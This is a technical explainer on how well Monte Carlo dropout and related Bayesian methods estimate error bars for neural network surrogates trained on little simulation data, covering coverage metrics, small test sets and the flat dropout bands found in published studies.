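# How reliable Monte Carlo dropout and Laplace uncertainty estimates are for neural network surrogates trained on little data

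## What does it mean for a surrogate's error bars to be right?

A surrogate is a fast model used in place of a slow or expensive simulation or experiment. An engineer runs the simulation at a limited number of input settings, fits a model to the inputs and outputs, and uses it to predict the output at other settings. The model can be a polynomial, a Gaussian process (defined below) or a neural network. A model fitted to a few dozen runs will be wrong by an unknown amount between them, so users want an error bar with each prediction. For neural networks, the error bars often come from approximate Bayesian methods. Two of the most common are Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off, and the Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. To judge whether these methods work when runs are scarce, we first need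 to define a correct error bar.

Car crash simulation is a useful running example. Simulating a full-vehicle crash takes roughly 10 to 15 hours per design on a computing cluster, according to *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026). The neural surrogate in that paper, built for a smaller benchmark model, takes 2.6 seconds. Suppose a design team varies five inputs, such as the thicknesses of five steel parts, and can run 50 full simulations, which would take three to four weeks one after another. Fifty runs matches a common rule of thumb of ten runs per input. *A representation theorem for stochastic processes with separable covariance functions* (2017) criticizes the experiment supporting this rule because all its test functions came from one simple family, in which the effects of the inputs roughly multiply. So 50 runs may well be too few,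 and the team can't tell from the rule alone.

The surrogate predicts that a new design will let the barrier intrude 180 mm, and the limit is 190 mm. The engineer accepts the design if the error bar is ±5 mm, but runs another simulation if it is ±25 mm. If the bar is ±5 mm when errors of 25 mm are normal, the engineer may accept an unsafe design. If it is ±60 mm for every design, the engineer has to simulate them all, and the surrogate saves no work. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) lists the decisions that depend on error bars in computer-aided engineering: whether a new shape warrants a solver run, where the predicted field may be unreliable, and how much confidence to place in a derived number such as drag. Error bars are also used to choose the next simulation and as inputs to other calculations. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference*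 (Roberts, Dietze and Huggins, 2026) reviews the use of surrogates to infer unknown physical parameters, which can take 100,000 to 10 million model evaluations. Ignoring the surrogate's error can make the parameter estimates biased and overconfident.

### Why a prediction misses

A prediction can be wrong for three reasons. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the function itself. Many functions are consistent with 50 runs, and a 51st would rule some of them out. Observation noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is random scatter in the measured output that remains however many measurements one takes. Misspecification means that no setting of the model's weights reproduces the true function.

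Most simulators are close to deterministic. The same inputs and solver settings give the same output, so there is almost no observation noise. *Using Bayesian deep learning approaches for uncertainty-aware building energy surrogate models* (2020) concludes from this that only epistemic uncertainty remains, and that enough data could in theory reduce it to zero. Swinburne and Perez (2024) disagree in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*. No single set of parameters lets their surrogates of atomic-scale physics calculations match every training point. As data accumulate, the standard Bayesian uncertainty about the parameters shrinks towards zero, but the misfit remains.

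Suppose the true function is $y = x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, without noise, and the surrogate is a straight line. The best line is flat, at height 1/3, and is off by 1/3 in the middle and 2/3 at the ends. With 10,000 runs, a Bayesian calculation determines the line's height to within a few thousandths, but the errors remain as large as before. A modeller might instead treat the leftover error as noise and estimate its size from the data. The resulting 95% band has a constant half-width of about 0.58 and looks excellent because it contains the truth across about 96% of the interval. However, it always misses at the two ends, because the misfit is not random. Tangsali and colleagues face the same issue with deterministic crash and airflow data, and they interpret the leftover variance that their model learns as model discrepancy, not physical randomness.

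Swinburne and Perez work with far more training points than parameters, while scarce-data surrogates are in the opposite situation. The network in Chavare's *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) has 6.07 million weights, and its training set has 85 simulations of a bumper beam, varying two sheet thicknesses. Each simulation supplies displacements at thousands of mesh nodes, but there are still only 85 designs. A network that large can usually fit every run, so epistemic uncertainty is the main problem. Misspecification remains, since a network with a limited training budget or an unsuitable architecture may still be unable to match the true function between the runs.

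Usage of these terms varies. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) describes three views of how misspecification relates to epistemic uncertainty and finds that the most common one ignores misspecification. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, go further and call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall under either label depending on the model and its inputs. For a surrogate, distinguishing a lack of data from a wrong model is useful in practice because more runs can fix only the lack of data.

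### From weights to a band

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights $w$ before any data arrive. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ then reweight it: settings of the weights that reproduce the runs well gain probability, and settings that do not lose it. The result is the posterior, $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$. A prediction at a new input $x$ averages over all the settings that remain plausible:

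$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

This average is the predictive distribution, and the band is an interval of it, such as the central 95%. Suppose only three settings of the weights are plausible given the data, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they predict intrusions of 170, 180 and 200 mm. The predictive mean is 179 mm and the standard deviation is about 11 mm. All of that spread comes from differences between the predictions of networks that fit the training runs. At an input close to a training run, the three predictions would be nearly equal and the band would be narrow.

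When outputs are noisy, an error band can describe either the underlying function or a new observation, and researchers have to state which they are testing. Roberts and colleagues separate the two distributions, and the variance for a new observation is larger by the noise variance. A band for observations can therefore be far too wide for the function. With a deterministic simulator the two bands coincide, but the modeller still has to set a noise level in $p(y \mid x, w)$, and a value picked for convenience changes the posterior.

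Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network, because it runs over every weight at once. Every method discussed below replaces it with an approximation that takes less computation.

### Three yardsticks

Comparisons of neural network error bars lean on three reference methods.

A Gaussian process skips the weights and puts a prior directly on functions. Any finite set of outputs has a joint Gaussian distribution, and a covariance function $c(x, x')$ sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs go together, usually by their distance. After the runs come in, the variance at a new input is

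$$c(x,x) - \mathbf{c}_x^{\top} C^{-1} \mathbf{c}_x,$$

where $\mathbf{c}_x$ holds the covariances between the new input and the training inputs, and $C$ those among the training inputs. The subtracted term is what the runs have taught. With one noise-free training point the formula reduces to $s^2(1-\rho^2)$, where $s^2$ is the prior variance and $\rho$ the correlation with that point: zero at the run itself, rising to the full $s^2$ far away. The band therefore widens in gaps by construction. Exact computation costs time proportional to $N^3$, which is no obstacle at $N = 50$. In Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, Gaussian processes are one of two families that receive full treatment; neural networks get a paragraph, because in many practical settings their uncertainty estimates are "not yet as reliable".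 A Gaussian process can be wrong too, for example when the true function changes quickly in one region and slowly in another while the covariance function assumes one rate everywhere.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the neural network's own posterior by simulating a particle that moves over a surface defined by the posterior density. If run for long enough, it samples the exact posterior, so *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) treats it as the gold standard, but also calls it highly impractical. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) spread the computation over 512 specialised processors to apply it to modern image and text classifiers, where a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. A small network with 50 training points needs far less computation. Even then, a chain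 that isn't run for long enough can stay in one part of the posterior and underestimate its spread.

A deep ensemble is several copies of one network, trained from different random starts, whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. It needs no prior, only repeated training. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles matched the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more closely than did standard variational inference, a common method that fits a simple distribution to the posterior. But an ensemble doesn't measure distance from the training data. Tangsali and colleagues point out that members that settle on similar solutions give a narrow band even where their shared prediction is wrong. The spread is also a rough estimate, since for Gaussian predictions a standard deviation estimated from five members is uncertain by about 35%, and one from ten members by about 24%.

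### Coverage, width and likelihood

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the band. For $M$ test points with predictions $\mu_i$ and half-widths $h_i$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big(|y_i - \mu_i| \le h_i\big),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A band with a nominal level of 95% should score about 95%. Below that the method is overconfident. Coverage on its own is easy to obtain, since a wide enough band contains everything, and so Chavare reports the mean width next to it. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) notes a related blind spot: once coverage reaches 100% it gives no information on how much too wide the band is. Width without coverage is no better, because a band of zero width would win. At equal coverage the narrower band is the better one.

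Both numbers are averages, so they can hide poor coverage in one region. Suppose a surrogate's error never exceeds 0.1 near the training runs, where 90% of the test points lie, and equals 1.0 in a gap that holds the other 10%. A nominal 90% band with a constant half-width of 0.2 covers every point near the data and none in the gap, so its overall coverage is 90%, matching the nominal level. An engineer who relies on the band in the gap, where a warning is needed, will be wrong every time. A band with half-width 0.1 near the data and 1.0 in the gap would cover every point, and its average half-width would be slightly smaller, at 0.19.

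The remedy is to measure coverage within groups of test points, which is called local coverage. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) describes grouping points by the size of the predicted uncertainty or by an input feature. In the example, grouping by distance to the nearest run would give 100% coverage in one group and 0% in the other.

Coverage also depends on which quantity is tested. If a surrogate predicts displacement at 100 nodes with a standard deviation of 1 mm each, the standard deviation of their average is 0.1 mm when the errors are independent and 1 mm when they are perfectly correlated. Error bars that are right at each node can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten for the average an engineer uses, if the surrogate misjudges how the errors are correlated.

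Negative log-likelihood condenses prediction and band into one score. It is the average of $-\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \mathcal{D})$ over the test points, and lower is better. For a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation $\sigma$ each point contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

so a wide band pays through the first term and a confident mistake pays through the second. This score does catch the gap. The constant band corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12, and an error of 1.0 adds roughly 34 at each gap point. With the wider band the same error adds 1.4, plus 1.6 for the extra width. The weakness is the reverse of coverage's: a handful of points can decide the total, and the total does not reveal whether a bad score came from poor predictions or from poor bands. Nor does the number mean much by itself. Switching the output from millimetres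 to metres lowers it by 6.9.

### How little a small test set can tell

A team with 50 runs will not hold many back for testing. Suppose 20 test points are available and the band really does cover 95% of the time. The measured coverage then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 20} \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5 percentage points. One test point more or less inside the band moves the result by 5 points as well. A perfect 95% band catches 18 or fewer of the 20 in about a quarter of all such tests, while a band that covers only 90% catches 19 or 20 in nearly two fifths of them. *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (2024) recommends attaching a confidence interval by the continuity-corrected Wilson method, a standard technique for proportions. For 19 hits out of 20 that interval runs from 73% to almost 100%. Getting the standard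 error down to one percentage point would take 475 test points, nearly ten times the whole simulation budget.

Testing rival methods on the same 20 points removes some of the luck, but if two methods differ on only one point, that is too little to rank them. Estimates of local coverage are even less precise, because splitting the points into five groups of four gives each group's estimate a standard error of 11 percentage points.

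Studies of time-dependent simulations can seem to have more test data than they do. Chavare holds out five crash simulations and checks the band at 101 time steps in each, which makes 505 comparisons. But a curve that is outside the band at one step is likely to be outside it at the next, so the evidence is closer to five tests than to 505. A band that contained the full curve in only 70% of crashes would still contain all five curves about one time in six. Negative log-likelihood also has sampling error. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) put an interval of two standard errors around each score and treat one score as better only when the intervals do not overlap.

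### A faithful posterior and a band that covers

Researchers judge these methods by two easily confused standards, and a method can meet either one while failing the other. The first is how close the method comes to the exact posterior, which researchers measure by comparing it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The second is whether the error bars contain the true value.

Deshpande and colleagues used a small example to show that a poor approximation to the posterior can score well. They drew 100 points from a line whose noise grows with $x$ and fitted a model that assumes constant noise. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. They then took an accurate approximation and inflated its variance step by step. The further it moved from the exact posterior, the more of the data its predictions covered and the better its likelihood on 10,000 test points, because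 the extra spread in the weights made up for the model's wrong assumption about the noise. The best-scoring version put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99, a range too wide to rule out a slope of zero.

The straight line fitted to the parabola fails in the opposite way. Its posterior can be exact, yet with enough runs its error band misses the true curve almost everywhere.

In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to neural networks trained on 500 noisy samples of a known one-dimensional curve, and the resulting uncertainty bands were too narrow. When they trained on the middle of the range and tested on the ends, coverage fell to almost zero. Variational inference, supposedly the cruder method, gave better bands in most of their comparisons. Sheinkman and Wade note that the chains may have failed to explore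 the posterior. The exact posterior could also be overconfident because of the model or its prior, and their result cannot separate the two explanations. Better sampling would widen the bands if the sampler is at fault, but would otherwise reproduce the same narrow bands more exactly.

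## Why does Monte Carlo dropout give bands that ignore where the data are?

Monte Carlo dropout is popular because anyone who has trained a network with dropout can get error bars from it without changing the network or training a second one. But the bands are often about as wide in the middle of a gap between training runs as they are next to a run. The cause is how the method generates its spread.

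### The procedure

Researchers introduced dropout in 2012 to prevent overfitting, and Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe how it works and what others have built on it. At each training step, dropout switches off every unit in a layer with probability $p$, the dropout rate. A common version divides the outputs of the remaining units by $1-p$, so that the layer's average signal keeps its size. Normally dropout ends with training, and the full network makes the predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

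1. Train the network with dropout, usually together with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.
2. Feed in a new design with dropout still active. A random mask decides which units are off.
3. Repeat this $T$ times, with the same trained weights and a new mask each time.
4. Use the average of the $T$ outputs as the prediction and their variance as the epistemic uncertainty.
5. If the band has to cover noisy measurements, add the noise variance.

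Suppose five passes for one car design predict intrusions of 176, 179, 181, 183 and 186 mm. The mean is 181 mm and the standard deviation is about 3.8 mm, so the 95% band is roughly ±7.5 mm.

Five passes are too few for a stable estimate, just as five ensemble members are. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 7% with 100 passes and 2% with 1,000. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-Level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, reduce the computation needed for a precise estimate. Their method combines many estimates from a few passes each with a small number of estimates from many passes, and reuses dropout masks between them so that most of the random error cancels. On two physics problems, it gave less sampling error for the same computation. However, extra passes only bring the estimate closer to the variance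 that dropout produces, and Pim and Pryer acknowledge that this variance can be miscalibrated. If dropout's true spread is 4 mm and typical errors are 12 mm, the estimate will still be about 4 mm after a million passes.

### Why dropout might approximate a posterior

Gal and Ghahramani use variational inference to argue for treating this spread as epistemic uncertainty. They look for the distribution closest to the posterior within a family where the weights leaving a unit are all zero with probability $p$ and otherwise take their learned values.

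They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Minimising it means minimising the sum of two terms: the expected misfit to the training data, and a penalty for moving away from the prior. Drawing one random mask per training point turns the first term into the ordinary training error under dropout. Gal and Ghahramani approximate the second by a multiple of the squared weights, which is ordinary weight decay. For Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the sum is proportional to

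$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n-\hat y_n)^2 + \frac{(1-p)\,\ell^2\sigma^2}{2N}\,\lVert M\rVert^2,$$

leaving aside a similar penalty on the bias terms. Here $\hat y_n$ is the output under a random mask, $M$ holds the learned weights, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of $1/\ell$. So anyone who trains with dropout and weight decay is already doing approximate variational inference, provided that the weight-decay coefficient satisfies

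$$\lambda = \frac{(1-p)\,\ell^2\sigma^2}{2N}.$$

This condition ties the dropout rate, weight decay, prior and noise level to each other and to the number of training points, but people often choose them separately. With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, $p = 0.15$, $\ell = 1$ and outputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1, 15 training points imply noise with a standard deviation of 0.06. With 15,000 points, the implied noise rises to 1.9, nearly twice the spread of the outputs. Keeping the noise level constant requires reducing $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/N$. A deterministic simulator has almost no noise, so the condition implies almost no weight decay.

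The variational justification for dropout also has a technical gap, because the divergence between a distribution concentrated on isolated points and a smooth prior is infinite. Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by giving each point a tiny Gaussian width. Foong, Burt and colleagues note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) that the dropout objective is not strictly a variational one. For error bars, it matters more whether any on-off distribution resembles the posterior, since variational inference finds the best approximation within its family, which may still be a poor one.

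### The variance of one layer

For dropout on the last hidden layer, the variance has an exact formula. Let the layer have $m$ units, and let $h_i(x)$ be the contribution of unit $i$ to the output at input $x$, meaning its activation multiplied by its output weight. With dropout on, the output is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1-p}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, h_i(x),$$

where each $z_i$ is independently 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 with probability $p$. The mean of $f(x)$ is the sum of the contributions. Each $z_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and dividing by $(1-p)^2$ gives

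$$\operatorname{Var} f(x) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i(x)^2.$$

Suppose 32 units contribute equally to an output of 1, so each contributes 1/32. The squares of these contributions also sum to 1/32, so at $p = 0.15$ the standard deviation of the output is $\sqrt{0.176/32} \approx 0.074$. If the trained weights are the same, the standard deviation is the same whether the network learned from 15 points or from 15,000.

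The dropout formula has no term like the one a Gaussian process subtracts for nearby training runs. It contains neither $N$ nor the location of any training run, and it depends on the new input only through the contributions $h_i(x)$.

The standard deviation in the formula depends on how the network divides its prediction among its units. If four units contribute 0.25 each and the other 28 contribute nothing, the output is still 1, but the standard deviation rises to 0.21. If half of the 32 units together contribute 2 and the other half contribute −1, the standard deviation is about 0.23. These three networks could make identical predictions at every input and still have bands that differ by a factor of three. The masks in earlier layers are also independent of the data, but the variance they add passes through the later layers, so no formula this simple applies.

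### How training changes the width

The trained weights are not the same at 15 points and at 15,000, so the data do influence the band indirectly. For squared error and dropout on the last layer, the expected training error at a point $(x, y)$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))^2\big] = \big(y-\bar f(x)\big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i(x)^2,$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the mean output. The second part is the dropout variance. Training therefore makes the band narrower at the training inputs, for example by spreading the work over more units.

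The training loss has no term for inputs without data, so nothing in training widens the band there, although a dropout network could in principle produce a band that is narrow at the data and wide elsewhere. Every input uses the same units, so a change that narrows the band at a training run usually narrows it in the neighbouring gap too. With a fixed dropout rate, the variance at the training runs can reach zero only if the units' contributions there do too. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) explains that a network with a fixed rate can reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and that with zero weights it could not fit the data. The paper calls this a "degeneracy".

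### Does the band narrow as data accumulate?

Ian Osband criticised dropout on these grounds in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected its calculation of the optimal weights and extended the analysis. They consider the simplest possible case, a network with $m$ weights and no input that learns to predict a constant. If the observations have mean $\bar y$, the trained network has variance

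$$\operatorname{Var} f = \frac{m\,p(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{\big(m(1-p)+p\big)^2},$$

which for large $m$ is close to $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\bar y^2/m$, the earlier formula with $m$ equal contributions. The number of observations and their scatter do not appear.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked this with 500 weights and 3,200 observations with a mean of 10. At $p = 0.2$ the formula gives a variance of 0.050. They measured 0.058 when the observations had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when it was 10. The uncertainty of an average is the standard deviation of the observations divided by the square root of their number, so the correct standard deviations here are 0.018 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. The dropout formula gives 0.22 in both cases, which is about 13 times too wide in the first and coincidentally roughly right in the second.

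The variance is also proportional to $\bar y^2$, so the band depends on where the output scale has its zero. If a network like this learned temperatures near 20 °C, converting the data to kelvin would make its band about 15 times as wide. Verdoja and Kyrki similarly found that in nonlinear networks trained on 32,000 noise-free points, the band was widest where the function was largest. The architecture can have an even larger effect. When they trained a network with an output bias (a learned constant added to the output) on noisy observations of a constant, the weights all went to zero and the bias alone fitted the data, so the band vanished. For widely varying outputs, they suggest using dropout only in the inner layers.

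In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer made a related argument, which Foong and colleagues summarise. Copying every data point ten times leaves the average training error unchanged, so the dropout band stays the same too. But if the copies were independent noisy measurements, the correct uncertainty would fall. This argument matters less for a deterministic simulator, because repeating a run adds no information. Verdoja and Kyrki's version still applies, because it concerns any additional data.

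One reply is that the modeller should reduce the weight decay as $N$ grows, as the condition above requires. Foong and colleagues mention this qualification, but it does not apply to Verdoja and Kyrki's example, which has no weight decay.

The more effective reply is to change the rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall agree with the critics that a fixed rate is wrong, and argue that it should fall towards zero as data accumulate. Their method, concrete dropout, learns the rate during training. It replaces the on-off switch with a smooth variable that is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so that gradient descent can adjust $p$ along with the weights. The loss also gains a term that depends on the rate:

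$$-\frac{m}{N}\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

$H(p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so this term pulls the rate towards one half, while the misfit to the data pulls it towards zero. As $N$ grows, the misfit dominates and the rate falls.

They tested the method on noisy points from a straight line, using 10 to 10,000 training points and a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The epistemic standard deviation fell as data were added, as it should. The learned dropout rates started near 0.5 in every layer and ended between 0.2 and 0.4. That change alone narrows the bands only a little, because the factor $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ falls from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.8, while the standard error of a fitted line falls by a factor of about 32 when the data grow a thousandfold. Any further narrowing had to come from the weights.

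When data are scarce, the learned rate depends mostly on the size of the layer and little on the data. For a layer of 1,024 units, the factor $m/N$ is about 100 with 10 training points and about 0.1 with 10,000. The learned rates in *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications* (2021) were at least reproducible, converging to the same values from any starting point. But each layer still has only one rate, and changing it rescales that layer's noise at every input at once, so it can correct the overall width of the bands much more easily than their shape.

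### Is the result a posterior at all?

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) argues that MC dropout is essentially not Bayesian. In its example, the true curve is a weighted sum of ten fixed bumps, observed with noise. Switching each of the ten weights on or off gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible curves, and dropout assigns all of its probability to these. The true curve is not among them, so dropout gives it zero probability.

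The zero is less damaging than it sounds. A deep ensemble of five networks also gives the true function zero probability, and its members can still lie on both sides of it. The positions of the 1,024 curves are a more serious problem. Each one is the fitted curve with some of its bumps deleted, whether or not the data leave any doubt about those bumps. In this example the exact posterior is known. It is a Gaussian over the ten weights, with covariance

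$$\Big(I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}A^{\top}A\Big)^{-1},$$

where row $n$ of $A$ holds the heights of the ten bumps at training input $n$. Every new observation adds to $A^{\top}A$ and reduces the uncertainty about the bumps that are high at that input. A bump in a region without data keeps nearly its full prior uncertainty. Dropout learns one number per weight, its value, and has no second number for how well the data determine it.

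Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another interpretation, in which dropout changes the model by attaching a random switch to each weight. Bayesian inference would use the data to update the probabilities of the switches, but dropout draws the switches from the prior. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial for engineers, lists the dropout rate among the values the user fixes. Concrete dropout partly answers this criticism by fitting the rate to the data, though not separately for each weight.

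### Choosing the rate

If the user fixes the dropout rate, the choice affects the width of the bands. In Verdoja and Kyrki's constant-output network, raising the rate from $p = 0.2$ to $p = 0.5$ doubles the standard deviation. The rate made little difference in one case reported by Gal and Ghahramani, who trained networks of tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave different bands early in training but nearly identical ones at the end. The weights can apparently compensate for the rate in some deep networks, but a user can't rely on this.

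People often choose the dropout rate that gives the most accurate predictions. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), accuracy was highest for rates between 8% and 18%, and 12.5% was chosen. For a regression network with fixed weights, moving from 8% to 18% would widen the band by nearly 60%, so accuracy alone leaves a wide range of possible bands. The best rate also changes with the task. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) used 10% for one set of small images and 5% for the much larger ImageNet collection, where 10% performed badly.

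Dropout can score well on test data if the user tunes on held-out data with a score that includes uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani did this on ten standard regression datasets of 308 to 515,345 points, choosing the noise level by its likelihood on validation data. Dropout got a better average test likelihood than two rival Bayesian methods on all ten. But they used dropout rates of only 0.05 and 0.005, on networks of 50 units. If all 50 units contribute equally, a rate of 0.005 gives a standard deviation of only 1% of the output. Much of the band probably came from the tuned noise level, which is the same at every input. On the Boston housing data, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 2.46 with dropout, 2.59 with the rate set to zero, and 2.57 for the better of the two rivals. Dropout helped there, but a network with only a constant band nearly matched that rival.

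Gal and Ghahramani say in their appendix that the dropout model "is not calibrated" and suggest rescaling its uncertainty. Like tuning, rescaling can correct the band's average width but still leave it too narrow in gaps in the data.

### A gap between two clusters

Foong and colleagues proved that Monte Carlo dropout restricts the shape of the band for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. The theorem assumes that dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs.

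The proof follows from the variance formula. A ReLU unit contributes its output weight times $\max(0, a_i(x))$, where $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant. The square of this contribution is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other, so it is convex, meaning that its graph never goes above the straight line joining two of its points. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the variance is too. Along a straight line between two inputs, the variance therefore never exceeds the larger of its two end values. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at one edge of a gap and 0.2 at the other, it is at most 0.2 everywhere between them. The argument works for every $p$, so learning the dropout rate can't change this, and neither can the choice of optimiser, prior or weight decay.

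A convex function can still rise beyond the outermost data, which fits Gal and Ghahramani's results on the carbon dioxide measurements. Past the last training point, their ReLU network's band widened, while their tanh network's band stayed bounded. A plot of extrapolation can thus make dropout look sensitive to distance from the data, even when its band would not widen in a gap in the middle.

Foong and colleagues also checked whether exact inference would widen the band in a gap between data points. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of points in two dimensions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide version of the network both gave much larger uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Dropout was as confident between the clusters as at the data. The approximation therefore causes the problem, since the same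 network behaves correctly when the inference is accurate.

A second hidden layer removes the theoretical restriction. Foong and colleagues proved that dropout networks with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function as closely as desired. One part of the second layer can set the mean while another sets the variance. The proof requires that dropout is not applied to the inputs. If it is, a network of any depth may be unable to have low variance at two points where its predictions differ widely. Concrete dropout avoids this problem automatically, since the learned rate for the input layer fell to almost zero on every standard regression dataset that Gal, Hron and Kendall tried.

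But ordinary training doesn't find these flexible solutions. Foong and colleagues compared dropout's standard deviation with that of the Gaussian process along the line between the two clusters. Dropout's was often about ten times too small in the gap and somewhat too large at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. Clusters in five dimensions gave similar results. They also started variational training from weights that already produced a wide band in the gap, and training removed it. This suggests that the training objective is partly responsible for the narrow band there.

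The consequences are clearest when researchers use error bars to choose which simulation to run next. Foong and colleagues tested this on a ship-propulsion dataset with 14 inputs. They started with five points and added fifty, each time choosing the point with the largest predicted variance. The table compares the root-mean-square error, averaged over 20 repetitions, with the error when they chose points at random. The outputs have a standard deviation of 1.

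| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen | Gaussian process, random | Dropout, chosen | Dropout, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Letting the Gaussian process select its own points cut its error by about a factor of three. With one hidden layer, selecting points by dropout tripled the error compared with random selection. In deeper networks it made little difference, except for an improvement of about 10% with three layers. The one-layer network kept selecting points in clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its uncertainty there did not fall.

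### A test with 15, 50 and 150 points

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested dropout at the sample sizes surrogate builders face. The true function was a sine wave plus a random quadratic, with one input between −1.3 and 1.3. They trained on 15, 50 and 150 points, with no points between −0.5 and 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.05. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, both with a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared this network with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network of tanh units, whose posterior they sampled with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

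All three methods predicted the function better with more data. The Gaussian process and the sampled network had narrow bands near the data and wide ones in the gap and beyond the ends. Dropout's band was about equally wide everywhere, at all three sample sizes. In places it was narrower away from the data than near them.

When Djupskås and colleagues then raised the noise to 0.2 with 50 points, dropout's band widened, but again by about the same amount everywhere. The variance formula contains no noise term, so the noise must have widened the band through the trained weights. But in Verdoja and Kyrki's experiment, a tenfold increase in scatter barely changed the band. Their network only had to learn an average, which extra scatter hardly changes, while a network that fits a curve has more ways to respond to noise.

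In the two-dimensional test, the training data surrounded a circular hole, and the true function oscillated inside it. No method could have predicted those oscillations from the data, but a good band would have widened there. The Gaussian process had higher variance in the hole. The dropout network had constant variance across the whole field, despite large errors in the hole. Data were not scarce for this network, which had 10,000 training points while the Gaussian process had 500. Djupskås and colleagues chose these numbers to make the two fit equally well.

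This evidence is limited because the functions are toy examples and the comparison of bands is mostly visual, with no coverage figures. The dropout network used ReLU units and the sampled network used tanh, so they differed in more than the inference method. The dropout rate and weight decay also stayed fixed at every sample size, which breaks the condition that ties weight decay to $N$. The study therefore arguably tested dropout as people commonly use it, not as the theory prescribes. Djupskås and colleagues report that tuning the regularisation and supplying the noise level to the loss did not make dropout's variance match the noise, but they add that rejecting the method fully would take further experiments. Still, the flat band is probably not specific to this set-up, because it agrees with the variance formula and with what Foong and colleagues found in deep networks.

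The predictions depended heavily on the random start of training. Across four seeds, the mean squared error ranged from 0.14 to 0.33, while the bands behaved the same way each time. A possible remedy is therefore to train several dropout networks from different starts and pool their outputs. When Djupskås and colleagues did this with 50 data points, the pooled band widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, much like the bands of the two Bayesian methods.

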